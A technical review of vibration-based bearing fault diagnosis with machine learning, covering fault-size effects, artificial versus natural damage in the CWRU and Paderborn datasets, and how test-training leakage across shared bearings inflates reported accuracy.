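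| Defect length | Entry to impact | Samples at 12,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 mm (7 mil) | 0.05 ms | 0.6 |
| 0.36 mm (14 mil) | 0.10 ms | 1.2 |
| 0.53 mm (21 mil) | 0.15 ms | 1.8 |
| 3.0 mm | 0.85 ms | 10.2 |

At the usual sampling rate, a CWRU recording cannot show the entry and the impact as separate events for any of the three usual fault sizes. It also contains nothing above 6 kHz, so it would miss the band where most of the exit energy lay in Singh and colleagues' simulation. In the recordings made at 48,000 samples a second, about seven samples separate the two events for the largest pit.

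Larger defects are easier to measure from the timing of the vibration signal. In doctoral experiments reviewed by Singh and colleagues, Epps etched defects of 0.2 to 3.0 mm into ball bearings and found that the time between the ball's entry and exit roughly matched the defect's size. Kogan, Bortman and Klein (2017), in *A new model for spall-rolling-element interaction*, derived a formula for spall size from the time to impact, and also covered larger spalls in which the ball touches the raceway on and off. *Vibration response characterisation and fault-size estimation of spalled ball bearings* (2017) describes a third impact between the entry and the exit.

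Other pairs of impacts are easy to mistake for a ball entering and leaving a defect. In tests that Singh and colleagues review, Sawalhi and co-workers recorded two impacts 1.3 milliseconds apart from a 0.8 mm outer-race defect and attributed them to the ball's entry and exit. They later repeated the measurements at speeds from 800 to 2,400 rpm and withdrew the explanation because the gap stayed the same, whereas the time to cross the defect would have shrunk to a third. Singh and colleagues attribute such double impacts to the burst that occurs when the raceways squeeze the ball again.

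### Why a bigger defect may not vibrate more

Early experiments suggested that a wider defect gives stronger impacts of the same shape. Epps found that radial load, speed and the defect's position in the load zone also changed the impacts' strength and shape. A large pit near the edge of the load zone can therefore produce weaker impacts than a small one at its centre.

When the gap between entry and impact is short, the ringing from the entry is also still present when the impact starts its own. The two can add up or partly cancel, depending on where the entry ringing is in its cycle when the impact comes. Suppose both events excite a resonance at 2.5 kHz, the two rings start in the same phase, and the entry ring is 30% as strong as the impact ring. In the CWRU bearing, the combined ring would be 1.23 times as strong as the impact's alone for a 0.18 mm pit, but only 0.81 times as strong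 for a 0.53 mm pit. The larger pit's impact would have to be about 1.5 times as strong as the smaller pit's to reach the same level. The 30% is an assumption, but such interference does occur. In a recording from a helicopter gearbox with an outer-race spall, the exit came about 0.3 milliseconds after the entry and reversed the phase of the vibration already under way.

The relative heights of the peaks can also change with fault size. *A novel fast short-time root music method for vibration monitoring* (2025) compared inner-race defects of 150 and 450 micrometres on a high-speed spindle. The second peak in the fault-frequency series was 0.45 times as high as the first for the small defect and 0.61 times as high for the large one. For a classifier trained on the small defect, the large defect's peaks would be at the expected frequencies, but their relative heights would differ from those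 in the training data.

The largest change comes when a spall grows longer than the distance between two balls. By then the passing balls have often worn its edges smooth, so it no longer produces sharp impacts. Sawalhi and co-workers tested a bearing with rough patches etched on both raceways. The envelope spectrum did not reveal the inner-race frequency, but a more elaborate method that looks for correlations between frequencies did. Spall growth also changes from steady to accelerating when the spall is about as long as the distance between two balls, according to *A new model for bearing spall size estimation based on oil debris* (2022), so the usual sign of a fault can fade as the damage starts to spread faster.

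Timing is also misleading at this stage because one ball enters the spall while the ball ahead of it is leaving. Pairing the two events makes the spall look smaller than it is.

Simulation cannot yet easily fill in the missing fault sizes. Singh and colleagues found that models generally predict fault frequencies well but amplitudes badly. Two of the detailed simulations they reviewed gave accelerations of 4,000 g and 15,000 g for bearings whose measured accelerations were 100 g and 10 g, respectively. Their own simulation gave a realistic 180 g. A classifier trained on simulated large faults could still learn the wrong vibration level.

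### Machined pits and natural damage

Spark-machining leaves a clean-sided hole in an otherwise undamaged raceway. The spark-cut trenches in the Paderborn dataset are 0.25 mm long and 1 to 2 mm deep. By geometry alone, a 6.75 mm ball sinks only about 0.002 mm into such a trench before it touches both sharp edges, so it doesn't reach the floor and the depth makes no difference.

A fatigue pit has an irregular outline and a floor shallow enough that the ball may touch it, and further rolling wears its edges. Lessmeier and colleagues expected their trenches and drilled holes to correspond poorly to real damage because the edges were so abrupt. They used a hand-held engraver to make rougher, shallower damage that was closer to a real pit.

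All twelve deliberately damaged Paderborn bearings have a single damaged spot, but eight of the fourteen from the life tests have repeated or combined damage, and three of those eight are damaged on both rings. In three of the fourteen, the main damage is dents that debris pressed into the raceway. The machined damage is at most 4 mm long, while one naturally damaged bearing has pitting 9.4 mm long across the full width of its outer raceway. Switching from artificial to natural damage in this dataset therefore changes the size and number of the defects as well as their edges.

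Damage at more than one point can even move the main peak. Models of bearings with two point defects add the impacts from each. If two equal pits sit half a ball spacing apart on the outer raceway, the impacts arrive evenly at twice the usual rate, so the first outer-race peak disappears and the second becomes the main one. Widespread roughness causes vibration over a broad range of frequencies, which is hard to tell from noise.

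The envelope spectrum hides some of these differences. Hendriks (2021), in *Vibrations-Based Machine Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared a spark-machined outer-race fault with a natural one in identical Paderborn bearings under the same operating conditions. The raw signals and ordinary spectra looked somewhat different, but the envelope spectra looked much more alike. Hendriks's experiments did not support the idea, suggested by this similarity, that a classifier would transfer best if it worked on envelope spectra.

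### The labels decide what an unseen size is

Suppose a classifier is trained on 7-mil and 14-mil inner-race faults and is then given a 21-mil one. If its labels specify only the location, the correct answer, "inner race", is among its outputs. The new size is then a shift within a class, and the classifier may or may not classify it correctly. If its labels combine location and size, none of its outputs is correct. The closest is "inner race, 14 mil", which has the right location but the wrong size.

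The widely used ten-class CWRU task has one healthy class and nine fault classes, one for each pairing of three locations with three sizes. *Polarized Direct Cross-Attention Message Passing in GNNs for Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) gives each pairing 140 training samples and 60 test samples. Every size in the test is also in the training data, so even a perfect score would not show how well a classifier handles an unseen size. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) describes labels by location alone as common for CWRU, and divides the Paderborn faults into four categories by location and origin. A classifier trained only on the two artificial Paderborn categories has no correct output for a natural fault.

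Counting fault size as part of the label can reverse a result. If a classifier labels a hundred 21-mil inner-race readings "inner race, 14 mil", its accuracy is 0% when both location and size must be right and 100% when only location must be. The error would not matter to a plant that only has to decide whether to replace the bearing, because the true and predicted labels both name a fault.

Including fault size in the labels also changes what a network learns, because it must then separate signals with the same fault frequency by their strength or ringing. In the CWRU data, each combination of fault type and size at one end of the motor comes from a single bearing, so the network can use any peculiarity of that bearing just as well as a true effect of size.

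Whether an OOD detector should flag the 21-mil fault also depends on the labels. If they name only locations and the classifier gets the location right, the flag is unnecessary. If they include size, the flag is justified because every available label is wrong.

Hendriks labelled the CWRU data by fault location, with one healthy class and one class for each of three fault locations at each end of the motor. Each fault class contained all three fault sizes. He also set out to keep recordings of the same damaged bearing from appearing in both training and test data. Because CWRU has one bearing for each combination of fault size and location, the network should then be tested on a fault size it had not seen for that class. His best network reached 80.1% on the test data and 100% on the training data. The test result was the highest of 150 combinations of input and network design, so the typical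 result was lower.

Some researchers hold out a fault size so that no bearing appears in both the training and test data, but Vieira and colleagues warn that splitting by fault size does not guarantee this.

### Training on artificial damage, testing on natural damage

Lessmeier and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on the Paderborn data when they published the dataset in 2016. They trained seven standard algorithms on one healthy bearing and six with artificial damage, three on the inner ring and three on the outer, and tested them on a different healthy bearing and ten with natural damage. They computed 23 features from each vibration recording and kept 15. They used only recordings from the basic operating setting, so speed and load did not change.

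The single algorithms scored between 62% and 66%. A majority vote of all seven reached 75.0%. The vote made one kind of mistake, and made it often:

| True condition | Diagnosed healthy | Diagnosed inner ring | Diagnosed outer ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (20) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Inner ring (100) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Outer ring (100) | 0 | 55 | 45 |

On these eleven bearings, the vote detected every fault and raised no false alarms, though the healthy recordings all came from one bearing. It would have worked well as a warning, but it failed to locate the damage.

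Lessmeier and colleagues then trained and tested on natural damage only, using three bearings of each class for training and two for testing, in ten combinations. The vote reached 98.3% accuracy, and its few errors came from two bearings with damage in the smallest size category. The researchers concluded that artificial damage alone is not enough to train a classifier for real use. However, the second experiment also trained on nine bearings instead of seven, and on three healthy ones instead of one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of natural damage. Adding three bearings with damage on both rings, which a single label could not fully describe, lowered the vote's accuracy to about 91%. Most of the errors were on the one bearing whose outer ring was more seriously damaged than its inner ring, which the vote mostly classified as inner-ring damage.

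Five years later, Hendriks used the same eleven test bearings and the same seven training bearings for convolutional networks with two convolutional layers. He varied the filter size, the window length and the type of input:

| Input | Lowest test accuracy | Highest test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | 31.5% | 55.0% |
| Spectrum | 32.3% | 55.8% |
| Envelope spectrum | 36.4% | 42.3% |
| Spectrogram | 30.4% | 52.2% |

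Five of the eleven test bearings have inner-race damage. If each bearing supplies the same number of windows, a classifier that always predicted "inner race" would score 45%. Many of these networks scored lower than that, and they also did worse than classifiers using the hand-chosen features from 2016. Hendriks attributes part of the failure to the small number of recordings available for training.

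The envelope spectrum made the two kinds of fault look most alike, but it had the lowest peak accuracy. Short windows may explain some of that, because the shortest lasts 6.5 milliseconds and an outer-race fault at 1,500 rpm produces an impact only every 13 milliseconds. But the longest windows hold about twelve such impacts, and networks using them scored between 36.4% and 36.7% whatever their filter size. Four bearings out of eleven is 36.4%, so these networks may have labelled the same four bearings correctly throughout and the rest wrongly. Similar-looking spectra were evidently not enough for networks trained on seven bearings to classify the faults accurately.

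### When severity and load change together

*Few-Shot Bearing Fault Diagnosis under Joint Fault-Severity and Load Shift* (Alsafari and Yafoz, 2026) presents a benchmark that combines changes in fault severity and load, because damage in a real machine grows while the load also varies. Alsafari and Yafoz compared six models in few-shot tests, in which the classifier receives 5, 10 or 20 labelled samples from the target before its final test. They kept these samples, the tuning data and the final test data separate.

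The models included a plain fully connected network and Deep CORAL, which adjusts a network so that its internal features have similar statistics on source and target data. A capsule network performed best overall, leading in 15 of 18 comparisons on CWRU. It is a small convolutional network whose final layer represents each class by a group of numbers and scores the class by the group's magnitude. It has 18,624 adjustable parameters, about a third as many as the fully connected network, and does not align source and target data.

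Besides accuracy and macro-F1, Alsafari and Yafoz report Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the accuracy and $p_e$ is the accuracy expected from random answers that use each label as often as the classifier does. A kappa of 0 means the classifier is no more accurate than such random answers. In the earlier example with 80 healthy readings and 20 faulty ones, the accuracy was 0.88 and such random answers would score 0.70, so kappa is 0.60.

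With five labelled samples, the capsule network reached a macro-F1 of 0.860 and a kappa of 0.818 on the harder of the CWRU targets. Several other models fell below a kappa of 0.60 when they had few samples. With ten samples, one of them, a modified residual convolutional network, had an accuracy 5.3 percentage points above its macro-F1, which suggests that it was failing on particular classes.

The Paderborn results were far worse. On real inner-race damage, with five labelled samples, the macro-F1 was 0.443. On outer-race damage, all six models had a kappa below 0.06, which is close to chance. Given a few examples, the best models adapt to a larger machined pit and a different motor load, but not to the change from machined to natural damage.

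The CWRU score probably also overstates performance. Unless the study mixed data from the two ends of the motor, the five labelled samples of a fault came from the same physical bearing as the test samples. The load shift is also mild, because the CWRU loads change the speed by only about 4% and barely change the radial force.

Lessmeier and colleagues' 2016 result of 98.3% shows that a classifier can learn natural damage when its training data contain several naturally damaged bearings of each class. In 2026, five samples did not make up for the lack of such bearings, and a plant could collect even those five only after the fault had appeared on its machine and someone had identified it.

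## Why tests on the same bearing overstate accuracy

The doubt about Alsafari and Yafoz's CWRU scores applies to many published results, because the training and test sets contain recordings of the same bearings. This overlap, a form of data leakage, makes test scores too high because a classifier can succeed by recognising individual bearings instead of damage.

### How the two sets come to share a bearing

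Training and test data overlap most directly when a researcher cuts a recording into windows and shuffles them. A ten-second CWRU recording gives 58 windows of 2,048 samples. If a random 80% of them go into the training set, almost every test window comes within a fraction of a second of a training window from the same bearing, with the same mounting and load. Jalonen and colleagues used a split of this kind to get their 98.4% accuracy.

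Overlapping windows make the problem worse. Hendriks moved his window by 3% of its length at each step, so neighbouring windows shared 97% of their samples. He kept all windows from each recording on the same side of the split, but shuffling the windows before splitting them would have put near-copies of the training data in the test set.

Repeated recordings, such as the 20 of each Paderborn bearing under each operating condition, cause a less obvious overlap between training and test data. Even if a researcher never splits a recording between the two sets, the test recordings can come from the same bearing, at the same speed and load, as many of the training recordings.

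Many researchers test a classifier on the same bearing under a different load, which they call a condition-wise split, because real machines run under varying loads. In the CWRU data, though, the change in load is mild, so this test is less demanding than it looks.

Matania, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance*, counted 416 recordings but only 12 distinct faults in the CWRU dataset, and 2,493 recordings but 26 faults in Paderborn. They described each window by its mean, variance, average absolute value and kurtosis (a measure of spikiness), none of which gives the spacing of the impacts. One of their classifiers copied the label of the most similar training window, and the other was a random forest.

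Accuracy was close to 90% with shuffled CWRU windows, but fell sharply when all windows from a recording were kept in the same set, either training or test. When all recordings of a fault were also kept in the same set, both classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class in the training data. On Paderborn, only the split by fault lowered the scores. Keeping recordings whole did not, probably because each bearing has so many near-identical recordings.

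The classifier that copies labels can achieve these results without any information about faults. If the training set contains a neighbouring window from the same recording, that window is likely to be the most similar to the test window, and its label is correct.

Leakage can also occur when the training and test sets share no bearings. Vieira and colleagues list several ways, such as scaling the signals with statistics from the whole dataset or trying many models on the test set and keeping the best.

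### How a bearing's signature can replace the fault

Recordings of one bearing have a lot in common besides the damage. Matania and colleagues point out that taking a test rig apart to change the bearing often changes the vibration. CWRU has only one bearing for each kind of fault, so a network can learn these changes as if they were signs of the fault.

Researchers at the bearing manufacturer SKF tested what networks pick up from these data. Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, trained two convolutional networks on half-second spectrograms, each long enough to contain more than ten impacts. The networks had to name one of 12 classes, which combined fault location and size, and they reached about 95% and 97% accuracy. The researchers then altered the spectrograms in two ways:

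- They replaced each frequency row with its average over time. This removes the timing of the impacts but keeps the overall strength of the vibration at each frequency. Accuracy hardly changed.
- They scaled each row to the same energy. This keeps the timing but removes the machine's resonances. Accuracy collapsed.

The averaging test is the stronger evidence because it shows that the networks did not need the timing of the impacts, which links a signal to a fault location on any machine. The scaling test is harder to interpret, since a network may fail on scaled images just because they look unlike its training images. Both results recurred on a second rig at SKF. One network also confidently diagnosed random noise as a 21-mil outer-race fault.

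Resonances differ from machine to machine, so a network that relies on them has little to use on other machines. Liefstingh and colleagues acknowledge that resonances may still carry some information about damage, because a defect can alter them slightly.

Hendriks compared the kurtosis of the CWRU recordings across loads and fault sizes. Kurtosis is about 3 for random noise and higher for a spiky signal. For outer-race faults at the drive end, with the three fault sizes pooled, it was 30, 34 and 32 at 1, 2 and 3 horsepower. With the loads pooled, it was 11 for the 7-mil fault, 3 for the 14-mil fault and 37 for the 21-mil fault. The 14-mil fault is no spikier than noise by this measure, so a network trained on a spikier fault would have to recognise it in some other way.

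### A toy model with a known ceiling

With real bearings, nobody knows the best score a classifier could reach on bearings that were not in its training data. Vieira and colleagues therefore built an artificial dataset for which they could calculate it. It has 48 bearings, half healthy and half faulty, with 40 samples per bearing and 51 numbers per sample.

Three of the numbers are fault features, which average 1.5 for faulty bearings and 0 for healthy ones. The other 48 are identity features, one per bearing. Each averages 8 for samples from its own bearing and 0 for all others, and is unrelated to damage in general. All 51 contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

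For a bearing outside the training set, only the fault features help. The best method is to average the three and answer "faulty" if the result is above 0.75, halfway between the two means. Averaging $N$ features shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, so with $a = 1.5$ the highest possible accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{a/2}{1/\sqrt{N}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{1.5\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \approx 0.903$$

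where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. No classifier can exceed 90.3% on new bearings except by luck.

The identity features are far easier to use. A cut-off at 4 separates one bearing's samples from the rest with about three errors in 100,000. Vieira and colleagues trained two classifiers on these data, logistic regression and a small decision tree. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of all the features, so it can learn a positive weight for the identity feature of every faulty training bearing and a negative weight for that of every healthy one. The tree can check at most three features per sample, so it can memorise only a few bearings.

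When the test samples came from the training bearings, logistic regression scored above the 90.3% ceiling and looked like the better model. On new bearings, the tree was better once the training set contained at least four bearings, so a researcher who relied on the leaky test would have chosen the wrong classifier. Training on more bearings raised the scores on new bearings and reduced the inflation from leakage, because individual bearings became harder to memorise and the fault features became more useful.

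### Splitting the CWRU data by fault size

The usual CWRU benchmark trains a network at one motor load and tests it at another. In 2022, Hendriks, Dumond and Knox objected that the faulty bearings are the same at every load. They proposed training on one fault size and testing on another, so that the faulty test bearings are new to the network. They argued that this is closer to industrial practice, where a plant may know a machine's speed in advance but won't have recordings of the particular bearing that will fail.

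Hendriks compared the two tests on four networks. WDCNN and ACDIN are existing convolutional networks designed for bearing diagnosis under changing conditions. AlexNet and ResNet are image networks already trained to recognise 1,000 types of images, and he retrained them on spectrograms. Each network chose between the same seven classes as in his other CWRU experiments, one of which was healthy.

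| Network and input | New load, same bearings | New fault size, new faulty bearings |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, spectrogram | 95.0% | 53.1% |
| WDCNN, spectrum | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| WDCNN, raw signal | 90.6% | 36.2% |
| ACDIN, raw signal | 88.4% | 37.1% |
| ACDIN, spectrum | 86.3% | 40.6% |
| AlexNet, spectrogram | 84.9% | 47.4% |

The average fall is about 45 percentage points. The order also changes, with AlexNet moving from last place to third.

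Some leakage between the training and test sets remained. As Vieira and colleagues point out, Hendriks, Dumond and Knox had only one pair of healthy bearings and could only divide its recordings by load, so the same two bearings appeared in both sets. Accuracy on new bearings is therefore probably lower than the figures in the right-hand column. For example, if healthy recordings make up a seventh of the test set and ResNet classifies them all correctly, its overall accuracy of 53.1% means only about 45% on the faulty bearings.

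Using the same healthy bearings in training and testing particularly affects fault detection, the decision that matters most to a plant. Matania and colleagues note that a maintenance team will probably replace the whole bearing whichever part is damaged. In *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches*, Abburi, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) also used different faulty CWRU bearings for training and testing but reused the healthy pair. One of their simplest classifiers then separated healthy from faulty windows perfectly, which it could have done just by recognising the healthy pair.

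Abburi and colleagues also used data from 15 bearings that a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University ran to failure. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, scored a macro-F1 of 0.78 with a random split and 0.31 when the training and test data came from separate bearings. Its accuracy fell only from 0.99 to 0.89, because about 92% of the windows are healthy. The researchers caution that the two splits have different test sets, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

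Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues (2024) found in *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* that accuracy dropped by more than 40% depending on how they split the data into training and test sets. They used older statistical methods on data from McMaster and Paderborn universities, so the effect is not limited to neural networks or the CWRU data.

### Testing one trained network on several test sets

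Besides leakage, less varied training data might contribute to these drops, because moving from a leaky split to a bearing-wise one takes bearings out of the training set. In Hendriks's load test, a network trained on three bearings for each fault class, but in his size test it trained on only one.

Vieira and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training a network once and changing only the test set. They used WDCNN with the same untuned settings throughout and gave it a separate yes-or-no output for each fault type. The table gives the macro AUROC, the unweighted average of the AUROCs for each fault type.

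| Dataset | Test recordings | Raw signal | Spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | Unseen bearings, other fault sizes | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| CWRU | Training bearings, new loads | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CWRU | Last part of the training recordings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paderborn | Unseen bearings | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Paderborn | Training bearings, new operating condition | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
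| Paderborn | Training bearings, repeat recordings | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paderborn | Last part of the training recordings | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ottawa | Unseen bearings | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Ottawa | Some training bearings, at a worse stage of damage | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Ottawa | Last part of the training recordings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Vieira and colleagues trained each network on three CWRU recordings, one each of an inner-race, an outer-race and a ball fault, all at the drive end and with the same load and fault size. They left out healthy recordings to avoid leakage through the healthy pair of bearings. This training data was enough for a perfect score on the same bearings at the other three loads.

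The fall to 0.63 on other bearings is partly due to their different fault sizes, and the CWRU data cannot separate this effect from leakage. Still, the perfect scores at new loads did not predict the fall.

Vieira and colleagues also examined the 15 internal features that counted most towards each fault type in one of these networks. The features were nearly the same at all four loads for any one bearing, but often quite different between bearings with the same type of fault. On unseen bearings, this network's AUROC was 0.95 for inner-race faults, 0.79 for ball faults and 0.54 for outer-race faults, which is close to guessing.

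The Paderborn test is cleaner because Vieira and colleagues used only natural damage and trained on several bearings of each class. On the raw signal, the network scored 0.54 on unseen bearings, and 0.87 on its training bearings when they ran under a new operating condition. The second score varied widely between splits, perhaps because some splits held out the 900 rpm recordings and others changed only the torque or radial force.

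Leakage also hid the most useful result of the Paderborn test, which was that the envelope spectrum was clearly the best input on unseen bearings. On training bearings under a new condition, the ordinary spectrum looked best, and with repeat recordings all three inputs gave almost perfect results.

The Ottawa scores rose least when the test included training bearings. This is partly because Vieira and colleagues replaced only the most severely damaged test recordings with recordings of training bearings, so most of the test set still came from unseen bearings. The dataset may also have limited the rise. Each Ottawa bearing appears in training both healthy and damaged, so recognising the bearing does not reveal whether it is damaged.

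### More bearings help more than more recordings

The fixed-network tests used untuned settings, but in their main evaluation Vieira and colleagues tuned the models and averaged results over 100 bearing-wise splits of each dataset. They added a fourth dataset, from Hanoi University of Science and Technology (HUST), with 33 bearings and machined faults. They compared WDCNN with a random forest that used the hand-chosen features described earlier.

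| Dataset | WDCNN, best input | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 0.93 (spectrum) | 0.86 |
| Paderborn | 0.80 (envelope spectrum) | 0.70 |
| CWRU | 0.75 (envelope spectrum) | 0.85 |
| HUST | 0.77 (raw signal) | 0.81 |

For the healthy class in the CWRU data, Vieira and colleagues discarded the recordings of the healthy pair and instead used the healthy bearing at the opposite end of the motor from each fault. They trained on healthy bearings from one end and tested on those from the other. This prevents the same healthy bearing from appearing in both the training and test sets, but the sensor position also changes between the sets, so the CWRU scores partly reflect that change.

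A classifier with an AUROC of 0.80 can still raise many false alarms in a plant. To catch 90% of the inner-race faults in the Paderborn data, the network would wrongly report an inner-race fault in 24% of the windows without one. For outer-race faults, the figure is 60%. At the same detection rate, the random forest on CWRU would raise false alarms in 27% to 42% of the windows without the fault, depending on the fault type.

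To test whether variety or quantity matters more, Vieira and colleagues varied the number of Ottawa training bearings from one to four per fault type. They kept the total amount of training constant by repeating smaller training sets more often, for example going through 24 recordings 900 times and 36 recordings 600 times. The average AUROC rose with the number of bearings. The other three datasets showed the same trend, though each allowed only a few splits. One recording of another pitted bearing would probably help more than fifty more recordings of the same one.

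The random forest's wins on CWRU and HUST fit the toy model, in which the classifier that could memorise more did better only on the leaky test. Vieira and colleagues suspect that part of deep learning's reputation in this field comes from leaky tests. However, they chose the network and its data augmentation settings on the Ottawa data and reused them on the other datasets, which may have put the network at a disadvantage there. The random forest also received information that the network had to learn, because computing the forest's features requires the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions.

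Splitting the data by bearing does not remove every shortcut either. A classifier could still recognize the Ottawa ball faults on new bearings by the missing load in those recordings, which may have raised the Ottawa scores.

Some studies report much better results on unseen Paderborn bearings. Lessmeier and colleagues reached 98.3% accuracy in 2016, and Vieira and colleagues cite two later studies, from 2021 and 2023, that report strong results with what appears to be a strict bearing-wise split. Vieira's group could not reproduce the results of any of the three studies, although all three describe their splits clearly. Nagaswetha and Pathak's neural operator also did well on unseen bearings when only the torque or the radial force changed.

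These results make it hard to say how well a classifier can do on new Paderborn bearings. The choice of bearings may explain some of the disagreement. Vieira and colleagues added two bearings to the original selection, and their scores varied a lot from split to split, with some close to chance. The 0.80 is best read as one careful group's result rather than a limit set by the data.

### How common the flaw is

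Vieira and colleagues searched *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing*, a leading journal in the field, for 2025 papers on bearing fault diagnosis with machine learning. From the 195 results, they randomly picked ten that trained and tested on a single dataset, then added eight similar papers from elsewhere. Eight of the 18 papers split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. None described splitting by bearing. Seventeen reported results of at least 97%, and five reported 100%.

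This is a small sample, and it leaves out studies that train on one machine and test on another, which avoid this kind of leakage. But earlier reviews had similar findings. Vieira and colleagues cite work that examined studies from 2008 to 2020 and found that 40 of the 41 using CWRU had designs open to this bias.

According to its abstract, the 2024 review by Wheat and colleagues found that six of 55 papers using Paderborn data handled the data-splitting problem properly and that ten were likely to be affected by it. The other 39 fall into neither group, so the review does not show that 49 papers were wrong. Later citations make the result seem more clear-cut. Vieira and colleagues, for example, summarise it as finding that only six of 55 papers split their data rigorously.

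### When a same-bearing test is fair

A same-bearing test can match real use. If a plant finds a pitted bearing, labels its recordings and keeps it running until a planned shutdown, a condition-wise split measures whether the classifier will still recognise that damage when the load changes. If one bearing is to be monitored for life, its own recordings are the most relevant training data.

Fault labels for a bearing become available only after it develops a fault. The bearing is then often replaced, so the classifier has to work on a new one.

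Healthy recordings are much easier to get than faulty ones because a plant can record every bearing soon after installation, so training on a bearing's own healthy recordings is realistic. It causes a problem in the CWRU data because the healthy test bearings also appear in the training data and the faulty ones do not. A classifier can therefore learn to label a bearing healthy because its recording resembles one from training.

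Vieira and colleagues point out that there is no leakage when a bearing's healthy recording is in the training set and its later, faulty recording is in the test set. A classifier that recognises the bearing would then wrongly label it healthy, so a good score is more convincing. The Ottawa dataset allows such a test.

Same-bearing tests are also useful as a quick first check, because a classifier that fails on bearings it was trained on is unlikely to do better on new ones. A high score, however, doesn't show that the classifier will work on new bearings.

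Plants often store recordings by sensor and do not track which bearing was fitted when, so they may not be able to split their data by bearing. Vieira and colleagues suggest that these plants test the classifier on sensors that were not used in training. A sensor also picks up vibration from neighbouring bearings, so it is safer to keep nearby sensors in the same split. If the classifier will have to work on machines the plant has never monitored, Vieira and colleagues recommend holding out whole machines. That is the hardest of these tests, because the speed, the load and the path from bearing to sensor may all change along with the bearing.

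## Five kinds of shift compared in one benchmark

Studies of distribution shift usually differ in their classifiers, windows and splits as well as in the shift itself, so the drops in performance they report are hard to compare. *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, 2026) tests the same eight models in six fixed scenarios, three on CWRU data and three on Paderborn data. A new CWRU load and a new Paderborn operating condition are the same kind of shift, so the six scenarios cover five kinds.

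Knap and colleagues assigned whole recordings to training or testing before cutting them into windows. Four of their models are classical algorithms that use hand-chosen features: logistic regression, a random forest, nearest neighbours, and XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors so far. The other four are neural networks, of which one is fully connected and three are convolutional, working on the raw signal, the spectrum and the spectrogram. For each scenario, they reran the most promising network with three random seeds, which set the starting point of training.

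| Scenario | Training data | Test data | Classes | Best network, macro-F1 | Best classical model, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU, load | 0–2 horsepower | 3 horsepower | 4 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| CWRU, sampling rate | 12 kHz | 48 kHz | 3 | 0.363 | 0.233 |
| CWRU, fault size | 7 and 14 mil | 21 mil | 3 | 0.512 | 0.401 |
| Paderborn, operating condition | Three settings at 1,500 rpm | 900 rpm | 4 | 0.537 | 0.491 |
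| Paderborn, damage origin | Artificial damage | Damage from life tests | 3 | 0.637 | 0.634 |
| Paderborn, bearing identity | All other bearings | Four unseen bearings | 4 | 0.326 | 0.355 |

Random guessing would score about 0.33 on three equally common classes and 0.25 on four. Only the load scenario comes close to the scores that most papers report. The fault-size score is in line with *Integrating Spatial and Temporal Features for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Sehri, Khalilian and colleagues, 2025), which gives 50–60% as the typical accuracy when researchers split the CWRU data by fault size.

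"Leakage-safe" in the benchmark's title refers to recordings. In the load, sampling-rate and operating-condition scenarios, the training and test recordings still come from the same physical bearings. The classifiers scored low in two of these three scenarios, so recognising the bearings did not help them much there.

The scores are also optimistic because each one comes from the model that did best on the target, and a plant has no labelled target data for making that choice. On fault size, the fully connected network scored 0.515 in a single run, while the other three networks scored between 0.25 and 0.31. On the load scenario, it scored 0.781, the lowest of all eight models, and the others scored at least 0.97. Anyone who picked a model by its load score would have rejected the one that scored best on fault size.

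The bearing-identity score depends on four test bearings, one per class. Suppose a classifier gives every window from a bearing the same label. If it labels two bearings correctly and assigns the other two to those bearings' classes, one to each, its macro-F1 is 0.33, close to the benchmark's result. If it labels three correctly and assigns the fourth to one of their classes, its macro-F1 is 0.67. A different choice of test bearings could therefore change the score a great deal.

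*Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition* (2026) uses a Paderborn protocol that reduces this problem. Each of its five rounds uses a different test bearing from every class, so all 15 bearings are tested. The protocol also holds out an operating condition, so both the bearing and the condition are new to the classifier.

### Why a new sampling rate breaks a classifier

The sampling-rate scenario keeps the machine the same and changes only how often its vibration is measured. Case Western Reserve University lists the same fault types, outer-race positions and loads at 12 kHz and 48 kHz, except for the 28-mil faults, which it lists only at 12 kHz. A classifier receives the measured values but not the time between them. The table shows how one outer-race fault at 1,797 rpm looks at the two rates, assuming that the surrounding metal rings at 3 kHz.

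| | 12 kHz | 48 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in one cycle of the ringing | 4 | 16 |
| Samples from one impact to the next | 112 | 447 |
| Duration of a 2,048-sample window | 171 ms | 43 ms |
| Impacts in a window | 18 | 5 |
| Width of a frequency bin | 5.9 Hz | 23.4 Hz |
| Bin that contains the ringing | 512 | 128 |
| Highest frequency in the recording | 6 kHz | 24 kHz |

A convolutional filter trained on recordings sampled at 12 kHz might learn to detect ringing that repeats every four samples. At a 48 kHz sampling rate, the same ringing repeats every 16 samples, so the filter barely responds to it. It would respond instead to a 12 kHz vibration, which the training recordings could not contain.

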